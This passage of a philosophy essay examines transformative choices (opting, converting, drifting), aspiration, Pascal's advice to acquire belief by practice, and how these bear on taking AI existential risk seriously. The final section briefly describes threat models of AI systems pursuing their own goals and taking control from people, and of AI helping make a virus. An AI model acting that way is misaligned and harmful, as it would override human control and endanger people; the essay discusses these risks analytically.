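3. She believes that she has a real choice, and that it will change her irrevocably.
4. The option she rejects keeps a "shadow presence" in her life, and she may judge her life by comparison with it.

Ullmann-Margalit's examples of opting include King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved, and the biblical Ruth, who left Moab to follow her mother-in-law. A young person talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician may also have to opt. Someone whose life changes because of an accident or a military draft is not opting, because she didn't bring the change about.

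Ullmann-Margalit thinks that a person whose core has changed can't really go back, so joining the community may meet the second condition even though 60 of the 100 people who tried it left. Someone who has changed in this way can wish she were her old self, but only as she might wish she were a Rothschild. This is plausible for someone who leaves after ten years of prayer, but not for someone who leaves after two weeks.

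### Opting

Ullmann-Margalit argues that opting replaces a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires that make a choice rational for that person. Opting changes how the person organises her experience, including what she notices and what she treats as evidence, though the general principles of rationality, such as maximising expected value, may stay the same. Ullmann-Margalit compares this change to a picture in which figure and background trade places. The opter knows that such a change is likely but can't foresee what it will be, so she has to choose using a rationality base that she is about to lose.

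A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become the "boring type" his friends had become. He finally had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he opted rightly, and then who is asking, who is answering, and on whose behalf.

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, replies that ordinary rational choice can handle such cases. The man can choose by his present preferences, taking into account what he expects to prefer later. If he hears that reluctant fathers often end up delighted, he may now prefer to take the risk, or he may still hate the idea of becoming boring. Sunstein (2023), in *Deciding to Opt*, says he should set preferences aside and ask which choice would make his life better, counting pleasure, purpose and variety of experience.

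Both replies are reasonable for a prospective father, but they help the sceptic less, because what she treats as evidence may also change. Her informed preferences can help her decide where to live, but not whether God exists. Sunstein's question also depends partly on whether God exists, since a life of prayer may have a different purpose if God is listening.

Ullmann-Margalit's argument concerns whether opters can choose the best option. She left open whether they can choose reasonably, and didn't conclude that they are irrational. She recommended that they break the decision into smaller, reversible steps when they can. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him first, and an academic offered a post in an unfamiliar country might teach there for a term.

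The opter can therefore use reasons before she chooses, when she gathers information and arranges a trial. She is responsible for taking the risk, because she knew she was taking one. It is harder to hold her responsible for every feature of the person she becomes, since she couldn't foresee them.

### Converting

A convert, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, also knows that her life is about to change, but she doesn't believe that she is choosing between viable alternatives. She feels compelled, and afterwards she condemns her old life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that the Apostles were converts rather than opters, as was Tolstoy when he went to live as a peasant. She also included people who converted to communism or away from it.

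An observer may not be able to tell the two routes apart. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so they changed religion without converting in this sense. Pascal was inviting unbelievers to opt, since he wanted them to choose faith and then acquire it by practising.

Ullmann-Margalit thought that reasons should guide opting, whereas causes and psychological motives typically produce conversion. Faulkner similarly denies that people choose their conversions. But feeling compelled doesn't show that someone lacks reasons. A mathematician who follows a proof can't choose to reject its conclusion, and she has excellent reasons for accepting it. Beliefs usually come without a sense of choice, so the contrast between opting and converting works better for ways of life than for beliefs. A sceptic should ask a convert who says he "had no choice"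 what he saw, and whether he would have felt the same if his new belief had been false.

Ullmann-Margalit also speculated that people sometimes escape a hard decision by letting one option come to seem inevitable. If the man did this, he is more responsible for the result than his story suggests. Even if he didn't, he chose whether to expose himself to the community's influence, and he can still check his new beliefs.

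### Drifting

A drifter knows that he is making decisions but doesn't realise that they add up to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that a series of small commitments can lock someone into a marriage or a career without any definite decision. They also reported a study in which lawbreakers often arrived at their careers this way. Ullmann-Margalit suggests Effi Briest, whose brief affair with an officer ends in catastrophe, as a fictional example of drifting, and contrasts her with Anna Karenina, who seems to have opted for her affair.

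Each step can be reasonable when the drifter takes it. Suppose the sceptic accepts an invitation to weekly dinners, then volunteers at the hospice, then takes a room in the community, and finally becomes a full member and hands over her savings. Her values shift a little at each stage, so she always values her present stage at 4 and the next at 5.

| When she is judging | Home | Weekly dinners | Hospice work | A room there | Full membership |
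|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| While working at the hospice | −4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| As a full member | −20 | −11 | −4 | 1 | 4 |

Every step is an improvement of 1 by the values she has when she takes it. But she would have refused full membership if offered it at the start, because it was worth −4 to her and staying at home was worth 4. Deciding one step at a time doesn't require her to make that comparison. If she first makes it while working at the hospice, the figures are reversed and she will carry on.

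This can turn out well. She is content as a member, and plenty of good marriages probably began the same way. But she never considered and approved the whole change beforehand, and when she later approves of it, she does so with values that the process produced.

The same small steps that Ullmann-Margalit recommended to the opter can therefore lead to drifting. Someone who lives with a partner before marrying him can keep the possible marriage in mind and decide against it. The sceptic could also go home at any time before she hands over her savings, but halfway through she no longer wants to. To avoid drifting, she would have to consider full membership before the first dinner, or very soon after it, and write down what would make her stop.

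If the guest could have seen where the dinners were leading but avoided looking, she is partly responsible for the outcome. Ullmann-Margalit thinks such a drifter may be deceiving herself. The members may share responsibility. Ullmann-Margalit notes in *Big Decisions* that a choice such as marriage is rare in one life but common across a population, so institutions can influence how people make it. A member who has watched thirty dinner guests become residents knows something the newest guest doesn't, and he ought to tell her.

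### Working towards a value one only partly understands

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who, unlike drifters, aim at the people they become. Callard defines aspiration as the rational process by which people work to care about something new. Her main example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, though she doesn't yet. The student may have to promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. Someone who wanted only a good grade would accept any method of getting one, but this student would reject a method that didn't help her appreciate the music.

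Callard says the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, which has two sides. One appeals to the person she is now, who wants the grade or the chocolate. The other reflects the person she is trying to become, who will value music for its own sake. The student knows she can't yet explain what is so good about music, and she expects to understand it better as she goes on.

According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Aspiration*, Paul and Ullmann-Margalit picture a person who deliberates and then decides to be changed, after which the change simply happens to her. Callard instead thinks that changing is itself something a person does, reasoning throughout. In another review of the book, Thomason says Callard points out that prospective parents spend time with children and imagine raising their own. The moment when they say "let's go for it" is part of a longer process and doesn't transform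 them once and for all.

This is a good criticism if Paul's argument depends on a single moment of choice, but it doesn't remove the unknown *x*. The student can stop attending concerts after a term, but parents can't have a child on a trial basis. Even if they prepare gradually, they still have to commit at some point.

Callard's account does make it easier to see how someone could be responsible for new values. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued that a new value either follows from a person's old ones, in which case it isn't really new, or doesn't, in which case she acquired it by accident. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the book, Callard offers a third possibility, in which the aspirant grasps the value partially and improves her grasp through her own work. She tries to reach her future self rather than design it, and "looks up to that self".

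In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. As he got fitter, running became easier and he noticed other things to enjoy, until he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though they changed. He also points out that people often act without fully understanding their goals. The music student can say that people she respects love music and that she wants to find out why.

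Katsafanas seems right that ordinary reasons can mostly account for these changes. But his examples support Callard's more general claim that people can act sensibly on reasons they know to be incomplete. The sceptic could do the same if she wanted to learn to appreciate silence or become more patient with dying people.

Aspiration also presupposes that the goal is worth reaching. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard describes valuing something as caring about it and taking it to be worth caring about. The aspirant may be wrong about its worth. The Point reports the philosopher Kate Manne's complaint that people often aspire to "bankrupt moral values", such as a thinner body or a fancier degree. A recruit to a deluded sect can work hard to become like its elders while only partly understanding what they value, and every step he takes may look like the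 music student's.

The difficulty is greater for beliefs. A student who hears nothing special in a symphony reasonably concludes that she needs more practice, because she already has good evidence that there is something to hear. If the sceptic takes the same attitude to prayer, she will treat a year of feeling nothing as her own failure, not as evidence against the doctrines. She can aspire to understand what the members mean by prayer without assuming that anyone hears it, but if she aspires to believe, she has already assumed that someone does.

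### Sudden and gradual change

De Cruz cites findings that most conversions are gradual, so Saul's sudden conversion is probably not typical. A conversion can also end suddenly after a long preparation. Stephen Bradley, for example, had been a hesitant Christian for nine years before the night that removed his doubts. People may remember such a night better than the years before it, so their stories can make the change look more abrupt than it was.

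Ullmann-Margalit gave a further argument that reasons can't guide such a change, however long it takes, because reasons belong to a framework and so can't justify the choice of the framework itself. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, objects that this treats a person's beliefs like a system of geometry, in which everything follows from axioms the system can't prove. Real beliefs are less orderly, and people can criticise even their deepest commitments when they see where those commitments lead. People disillusioned with communism or kibbutz life, for example, usually questioned the results first and the foundations only later.

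Ben-Menahem adds that doubts can persist within a framework for a long time. Mathematicians had worried about Euclid's parallel postulate since antiquity, without needing a standpoint outside geometry to do so, and their attempts to settle its status eventually produced non-Euclidean geometries. Ben-Menahem also draws on Hili Razinsky, who regards ambivalence as a normal part of rational belief. Someone who half believes and half doubts can understand both sides, so she is less likely to find her old view unintelligible from her new one, or the reverse.

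Gradual change therefore weakens the claim that an old framework can't assess a new one, but it doesn't guarantee a favourable assessment. Suppose the sceptic often feels a sense of presence in prayer. On her original estimates, 0.8 if the members' religion is true and 0.4 if it is false, her credence should rise from 0.1 to about 0.18. But every two months she halves the 0.4, and after ten months it is 0.0125. Her credence is then:

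(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.0125) ≈ 0.88

No single halving raises her credence by more than about 0.17, and she may find each one easy to accept. If she halved the figure each time because she had learned that fewer people than she thought have such experiences outside the religion, her old self could approve of every step and of the final result. If she learned nothing and simply grew used to the members' way of talking, the five halvings add up to one large mistake. Because the change was slow, she at least had five chances to ask what she had learned since the previous one.

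## Acquiring a belief by living as if it were true

The seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal recommended using habit to change one's own mind, which the sceptic who kept halving her estimate wasn't trying to do. His advice comes straight after his famous wager in the *Pensées*, the notes he left at his death. Pascal thinks everyone must bet either that God exists or that he doesn't. Someone who believes in God gains infinite happiness if God exists, and every other outcome is worth only a finite amount. So anyone whose credence that God exists is above zero should bet on God by believing in him.

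Pascal's imaginary interlocutor accepts the argument for wagering on God but protests that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to stop looking for more proofs and to work on his passions. He should copy people who once had the same trouble and began by acting as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal promises that this will quite naturally make him believe, and adds "et vous abêtira". The verb comes from *bête*, which means "animal" or, as an adjective, "stupid". Warman and Efird's *After Pascal's Wager* quotes a translation in which the practice "will make you more docile". An older translation, reprinted by Lumen Learning, has "deaden your acuteness". The interlocutor says that this is what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

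### Therapy or conditioning

The passage supports two readings. On the therapeutic reading, the interlocutor's passions prevent him from judging well, and practice calms them so that he can see what the evidence already supports. On the conditioning reading, practice produces belief regardless of the evidence.

Therapy of this kind can be respectable. A heavy smoker may find the evidence on lung cancer unconvincing because he can't bear the thought of quitting. If he stops for six months and then reads the same studies, he may judge them more accurately, although he has learned nothing new about cancer. Robbins (2015), in *Pascal and the Therapy of Faith*, interprets Pascal's project in roughly this way, as a philosophical therapy for agnostics.

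Conditioning is harder to defend. It fits what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* calls a "truth-independent" argument, which recommends cultivating a belief for its benefits, whether or not it is true. The wager also removes a safeguard. When the sceptic worked out whether a year in the community was worth the risk, the answer depended on how often such a year converts people to a false religion. With her credence of 0.1 and a 0.8 chance of converting if the religion is true, an infinite reward gives:

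0.1 × 0.8 × ∞ = ∞

No finite loss from a false conversion can change this, so the wager gives her no reason to prefer a practice that would convert her only if the religion were true.

The text doesn't settle which reading is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the manuscript is two sheets with handwriting running in all directions, full of corrections and afterthoughts. The word "abêtira" seems to favour conditioning, but the historian Étienne Gilson connected it to Descartes's view of animals as machines. Pascal writes elsewhere that people are automata as well as minds, and that habit moves the automaton, which carries the mind along. On Gilson's interpretation, the interlocutor has to train his body and needn't become stupid. This makes the word less insulting, but a trained body could carry a mind towards a falsehood just as easily. Pascal's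 next remark better supports the therapeutic reading, because he says the practice will weaken the passions, which are the interlocutor's great obstacles.

Even so, Pascal's remedy treats only the passions that oppose belief. Hope of heaven and fear of death can also distort judgement, and the wager has given the interlocutor a strong reason to hope. The smoker's cure works because he no longer has much at stake in the answer. A cure for religious bias would have to calm both the wish to believe and the wish not to, and having masses said seems unlikely to do that.

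### Deciding to believe, and remembering it

Pascal doesn't ask his interlocutor to simply decide to believe. If someone offered you a large sum to believe that there was an elephant in the next room, you could say you believed it, but you couldn't believe it just to get the money. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that this inability isn't merely a human weakness, because beliefs aim at truth. If you could acquire a belief at will, you would know that you could acquire it whether or not it was true, and Williams thought you couldn't then seriously regard it as a belief.

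A course handout from Harvard University contrasts this conceptual argument with one from the philosopher William Alston, who held that people just happen to lack the ability to believe at will, and that a strange enough creature might have it. *Acquiring Beliefs at Will* identifies the assumption that Williams's argument most depends on, which is that nobody can hold a belief in full consciousness while also recognising that they acquired it at will, regardless of its truth. That assumption is open to doubt. If you could will yourself to believe in the elephant, and then opened the door and saw it, you could remember how the belief began and still hold it because you had seen the elephant.

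People can influence their beliefs indirectly. One way is what Alston called "long range voluntary control", which means bringing about a result by doing something repeatedly over a long period. Warman and Efird adapt the philosopher Dorothea Debus's account of self-regulation, which requires a person to have a practical understanding of what shapes her beliefs and to be able to manipulate those influences towards her goal. She doesn't need to know the psychology, just as someone can type a letter without understanding computers.

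But this understanding could defeat her purpose. If she knows that the practice would have made her believe in any case, she has a reason to doubt the result. Jon Elster concluded from Williams's argument that nobody can believe something while thinking that the belief comes from a decision to believe it. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick list hypnosis, drugs, one-sided evidence and the company of believers as indirect routes, and suggest that they work by separating the decision from the belief so that a person can forget her motive.

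The philosopher J. Thomas Cook thought that people could change their beliefs without deceiving themselves. His example is a creationist who wants to become a biologist and sets out to acquire an evolutionary worldview. Once he has it, he can remember why he started and still believe in evolution, because he now has what he considers good reasons for it. This seems right, but the example is appealing partly because evolution is true and a biologist learns the evidence for it. A biologist who joined a creationist community to please his father might also end up with what he considered good reasons.

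Forgetting is therefore necessary only in some cases. The former smoker can remember everything about his cure and still trust his new judgement. If the sceptic thinks that her practice would have produced belief with the same probability whether or not God exists, she should return her credence to 0.1 when she remembers this, unless she has found other evidence. She might not manage to lower her credence, and DiPaolo's convert who wanted the beliefs to be true would be in the same position.

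The sceptic also has an option that requires no self-deception. Some philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim is to sincerely adopt it as a basis for what one says and does, perhaps with little confidence that it is true. *Evidence Through a Glass, Darkly* argues that Pascalian faith begins with acceptance. Jackson (2023), in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, argues that many people who take the wager have genuine faith, and that those whose credence is too low for faith can still hope that God exists. The sceptic could join in the prayers on these terms and openly keep her credence at 0.1, though she may find that hard if practice changes belief by itself.

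### Lowering the standard of proof

Warman and Efird defend Pascal's advice by explaining how the practice could work by changing a person's epistemic standards. In their example, two colleagues, Ainsley and Hector, have the same evidence that a café's biscuits contain no peanuts. Ainsley wrongly thinks that Hector has a peanut allergy, so Ainsley wants strong evidence before believing that the biscuits are safe. When Hector explains that he has no allergy, Ainsley lowers his standard and forms the belief on the evidence he already had.

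An agnostic might similarly find the evidence for God slightly favourable but dread being wrong in front of her friends and family. In a religious community, nobody would think less of her for believing, so she requires less evidence and comes to believe. For example, her credence might stay at 0.6 while the credence she requires for belief falls from 0.9 to 0.55.

This could well happen to some people, but it wouldn't help the sceptic. At a credence of 0.1, she would have to adopt a standard that let her believe things she thinks are probably false. The comparison with Ainsley is also incomplete. He relaxed because he learned that a mistake would do less harm than he had feared. The agnostic's new friends can make a mistake less embarrassing, but if she gives the community ten years and most of her savings, a mistake will do her more harm than before.

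Garber raises two objections to Pascal's regimen. The first is that it changes beliefs without education, study or training of the senses. The second is that other regimens would produce other beliefs. Someone who studies the Talmud and keeps kosher may become a believing Orthodox Jew, and someone who joins a coven may come to believe in magic. Warman and Efird reply to the first objection that the new belief still depends on the person's evidence and standards, unlike a belief that a pill puts directly into her head. But the regimen is like Schoenfield's other pill, which also changes the person's standards, and people would still refuse that pill.

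Warman and Efird answer the second objection by pointing out that you might not believe Parliament passed the Secret Ballot Act in 1872 if you hadn't taken a course in British history, but that this is no reason to doubt it. They are right that a belief can depend on an accident and still be rational. However, the course would probably have taught a different date if Parliament had passed the Act in a different year, whereas the coven would presumably teach magic whether or not magic worked. Warman and Efird conclude only that, for all anyone knows, a belief acquired through Pascal's regimen can be rational. This doesn't give the sceptic a reason to expect, before she starts, that the belief would be true.

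### Experiments on practice and assertion

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, reports the classic experiment on whether saying something changes what people think. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. Some were then paid $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been, from −5 to +5. Each group had 20 students.

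| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told nobody the tasks were enjoyable | −0.45 |
| Said so for $20 | −0.05 |
| Said so for $1 | +1.35 |

Festinger and Carlsmith thought the students paid $1 had too little excuse for lying and reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said. If they were right, an infinite reward should be a poor way to produce belief, because it would excuse any amount of pretending.

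A much larger study casts doubt on the explanation but not on the basic effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024), 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories wrote essays. Some argued against their own opinion after experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse, some did so with little choice, and others wrote on a neutral subject. Those who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the view they had defended than those who wrote neutral essays. The degree of choice made no significant difference, contrary to Festinger's theory.

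Hearing a claim repeatedly also makes it more believable. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate their confidence that 60 plausible statements were true, on each of three occasions two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared every time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of these statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of new statements did not rise. Ratings rose for false statements as well as true ones, so the students' growing confidence was not evidence that a statement was true. But the statements concerned obscure matters about which few students had any opinion, and a rise of half a point is much smaller than the change in belief involved in a conversion.

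*Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) compares winners and losers of the lottery that Pakistan used to allocate places on the pilgrimage to Mecca, using a survey of about 1,600 applicants. The lottery should have made the two groups alike beforehand. The pilgrims later prayed and fasted more, relied less on local customs such as amulets, and were more likely to believe in harmony between religions. But they were already Muslims, and they had met Muslims from all over the world, so some of them may have changed their beliefs because of what they learned from others rather than through religious practice.

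In *Randomizing Religion* (2021), Bryan, Choi and Karlan randomly chose which of 6,276 very poor households in the Philippines would be offered an evangelical Protestant course of 15 weekly half-hour sessions. Six months after the course ended, the households offered it were more religious than the others. After thirty months they were no longer more religious, though more of them now called themselves Protestant and fewer called themselves Catholic.

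None of these studies tests Pascal's advice directly, since none had convinced unbelievers attend mass for a year. Together they make it likely that assertion and participation can shift beliefs somewhat, without any new argument. They give little support to Pascal's confidence that the interlocutor will end up believing, and the Philippine result suggests that he might have to keep going to mass to maintain any belief he gained.

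### Training an ear and training an eye

In many sensible kinds of training, people also have to act before they understand. A music student practises naming intervals that sound alike to her, and a laboratory trainee looks for parasites in what looks to him like a purple smear. Both trust a teacher's word that there is something to perceive, and both may change how they perceive things without hearing an argument.

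Suppose a trainee examines 40 blood slides, half of them infected. He might learn to see the parasites, or he might learn only that his supervisor approves when he reports them.

| Trainee | Says "infected" on infected slides | Says "infected" on clean slides | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| After learning to see parasites | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 36 of 40 |
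| After learning to say "infected" | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

In both cases he finds eight more infected slides than before, and he may feel equally sure. His answers on the clean slides distinguish the two cases. Someone who doubts that parasites exist could still mark the test by checking which patients fall ill. The music student can similarly check an answer by playing the interval on a piano.

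Pascal advises an unbeliever to acquire faith by acting as if he already believed. This training rewards only belief, whereas a good laboratory course includes clean slides and rewards a correct "no" as much as a correct "yes". Prayer would be more like ear training if experienced members of the religion could distinguish a genuine sense of God from a feeling with another cause without knowing the circumstances, and if they sometimes told a keen beginner that he hadn't felt the real thing. Some religious traditions do train people to distrust their own visions. But unless someone can check the experienced members' judgments in another way, the members might only be learning to agree with one another.

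Not all respectable training passes such a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a would-be wine connoisseur as another example of what Callard calls aspiration. A blind tasting can show whether she can tell two grapes apart, but not whether one wine is finer. Perhaps she is partly learning to enjoy what her teachers enjoy, which is harmless in matters of taste. Pascal similarly promises his interlocutor that he will become honest, humble and generous. His friends could check whether he had, and the improvement would be a good reason to go on practising, but a practice can make people kinder even if God does not exist.

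### Who would collect the reward

If the practice works, the person who enters heaven will be a convert with new values and goals. Chan (2019), in *Transformed By Faith*, argues that the wager therefore can't appeal to the unbeliever's self-interest, since even infinite happiness for the convert would do the unbeliever no good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she distinguishes metaphysical identity from practical identity, which consists of things like core preferences and life goals. The convert is metaphysically the same person as the unbeliever but has a different practical identity, and Chan thinks self-interest depends on practical identity.

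*Animal Interrupted* (2014) had raised a similar problem for a theory on which people's own practices of care help determine what it takes for them to survive. Suppose members of one community base their concern for their own future on the body, while members of another base it on memory and character. If a teleporter destroys your body and builds a copy with your memories, the theory implies that you survive if you belong to the second community but not if you belong to the first. Some defenders of the theory also hold that changing your practices deeply enough creates a new person. On that view, accepting the wager "might be the last thing you ever do", as the paper's subtitle puts it. *Animal Interrupted* argues that if neither the old person's point of view nor the new person's has priority, choices such as the wager cannot be settled rationally.

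A defender of Pascal can reply to Chan that even a small chance of remaining the same person is enough. Suppose the interlocutor gives only a 1 per cent credence to the claim that the convert would still be him in the sense that matters. One per cent of an infinite reward is still infinite, so Chan's argument would have to make him certain that the convert would be someone else. This reply may depend more on the reward being infinite than on anything about identity, because it would defeat almost any objection that left some room for doubt. If heaven were worth only 1,000, the same credence would reduce its expected value to him to 10, and he might reasonably choose not to go to church.

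Chan's argument also depends on the wager offering only a reward. First Things' *Dilbert's Wager* describes a version in which unbelievers also face eternal punishment. An interlocutor who refused to change would remain the same person and suffer that punishment. If conversion replaced him with someone else, he would gain nothing from heaven, but he would have a strong selfish reason to convert because he would escape the punishment.

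## What it means to take AI risk seriously or to dismiss it

Pascal asked an unbeliever to change his life because of an outcome that was hard to assess but would matter enormously if real. People who argue about AI existential risk sometimes make similar demands. Suppose a friend tells a schoolteacher to take the risk seriously, and her brother tells her to dismiss it. Each could be asking for several things, only some of which might require anything like a conversion.

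### The claim

The case for worrying usually begins with a forecast that Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls the "superintelligence perspective". On this view, within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems. This feedback loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

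The forecast could come true without a catastrophe. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, discusses two ways superintelligence could cause one. The systems might pursue their own goals and gradually take control from people. Or people might use them to do terrible things. For example, an AI system could help a doomsday cult make a deadly virus. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power these systems would provide, whoever controls it. He takes most seriously the objection that societies have usually dealt with the dangers of new technologies as they arose, but he doubts that institutions could keep up this time.

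Some people think there is very little time. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, though he added that they might not. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity and the internet did, but expect these to come gradually and people to be able to shape them.

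### Four requests and their opposites

| What the request concerns | Taking the risk seriously | Dismissing it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Examine the arguments | Don't spend time on them |
| Credence | Hold a credence high enough to affect policy | Hold one too low to matter |
| Evidence | Count forecasts and theoretical arguments even without a track record | Count only track records and well-tested theories |
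| Way of life | Reorganise your life around the risk | Plan your life as if there were no risk |

People often leave it unclear which of these they mean. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is hard to tell whether they think the risk is negligible or would ignore it even if it weren't. People can also dismiss one claim about AI and accept another. The psychologist Steven Pinker, for example, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

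### Examining the arguments

The teacher can decide by her present standards whether to read about AI risk. A few evenings of reading won't deprive her of sleep or cut her off from her friends, so she has little reason to fear that it will impair her judgement. Good's theorem implies that if she weighs what she reads properly, she can expect to lose only time.

Her brother might reply that the people raising the alarm don't deserve her time. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. This could apply to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In a speech to economists, bankers and policymakers, published in *Import AI 477* (2026), he told them to expect significant, rapid change.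 Clark acknowledges that he is helping to cause that change.

Ball's point is a reason to discount Clark's testimony, but the teacher can check an argument no matter who makes it. Nielsen also points out that many people who worry about the risk have given up large sums they could have earned by building these systems. He criticises both sides, calling much of the writing about the risk bombastic or overconfident and saying that many people who dismiss it have never tried to understand the best arguments.

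Nobody can investigate every prediction of disaster, so a person needs some reason to start with AI risk. The disagreement about it among well-informed people is a reason, and she can recognise this without having taken a side.

### A credence high enough to matter

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

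Whether such a figure should affect policy depends on what the policy costs and achieves. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 on some scale, and a precaution that costs 1 would halve its probability, *p*. The precaution is worth taking if:

*p* × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1

So *p* must be above 0.2 per cent, and both medians are above that. If the precaution cost 5, *p* would have to be above 1 per cent, and the two groups would disagree about whether to take it. The teacher can follow this reasoning without changing her standards.

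If the teacher treats extinction as infinitely bad, the downsides of a precaution no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. They also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, a high credence in extinction would be a reason to oppose such restrictions, so she has to assess the proposed policy as well as the danger.

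The proposals vary a great deal. The scenario in *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team behind it now recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Such an agreement would need much stronger support than a rule requiring companies to report on their safety measures.

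### What counts as evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. They describe three ways a forecaster might justify one:

1. Induction uses the frequency of similar past events, as a car insurer does. They think nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction by AI.
2. Deduction uses a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
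3. Subjective judgement relies on the forecaster's skill, which someone could ordinarily check against their past forecasts.

They argue that checking past forecasts doesn't show who is better at forecasting very unlikely events. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, even when the true figure is one in a million. Using the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the first forecaster score better.

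This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's exact figure. But it doesn't support a low figure either, because someone who puts the risk at one in a million has no relevant record to point to. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. (Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform.)

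Other critics set a stricter standard. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who says there is no basis for the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström answers that this proves too much. He seems right, since by that standard nobody could ever have expected an invention before knowing how to make it. But his reply doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower objection, because they don't object to forecasting progress in AI.

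A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. You could reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces you have seen. But you have seen a star on only one of the six faces, so your "Belief" is 1/6. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

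Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. These figures are compatible with the following assessments, in which the probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by all the evidence for and against:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
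| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

In this example, both groups think the evidence for catastrophe is equally weak, and they disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim the groups really thought this, but he reports that the concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which looks like a difference in epistemic standards. He therefore wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is on each side. Asking this wouldn't necessarily favour people who dismiss the risk, since great ignorance makes a catastrophe more plausible.

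Nielsen similarly attributes the dispute to differences in how much evidence people need to be convinced and how comfortable they are with toy models, meaning deliberately simple ones. He compares it to early climate science, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they believed different toy models. Scientists began to develop satisfactory models only in the 1950s and 1960s. Arrhenius turned out to be right, but that doesn't show people should believe whichever toy model is more alarming.

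It may also be hard to produce the kind of argument doubters want. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that the most convincing case would be a detailed recipe for extinction, which nobody should publish. This is a good reason not to demand one, but it isn't evidence for the risk, just as the members' explanation for a year of dryness in prayer isn't evidence for God.

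### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who want to restrict AI development have to justify their estimates of the risk, because a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore examine reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate it. A reader commented on their essay that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who can't confidently say that restrictions would increase the risk.

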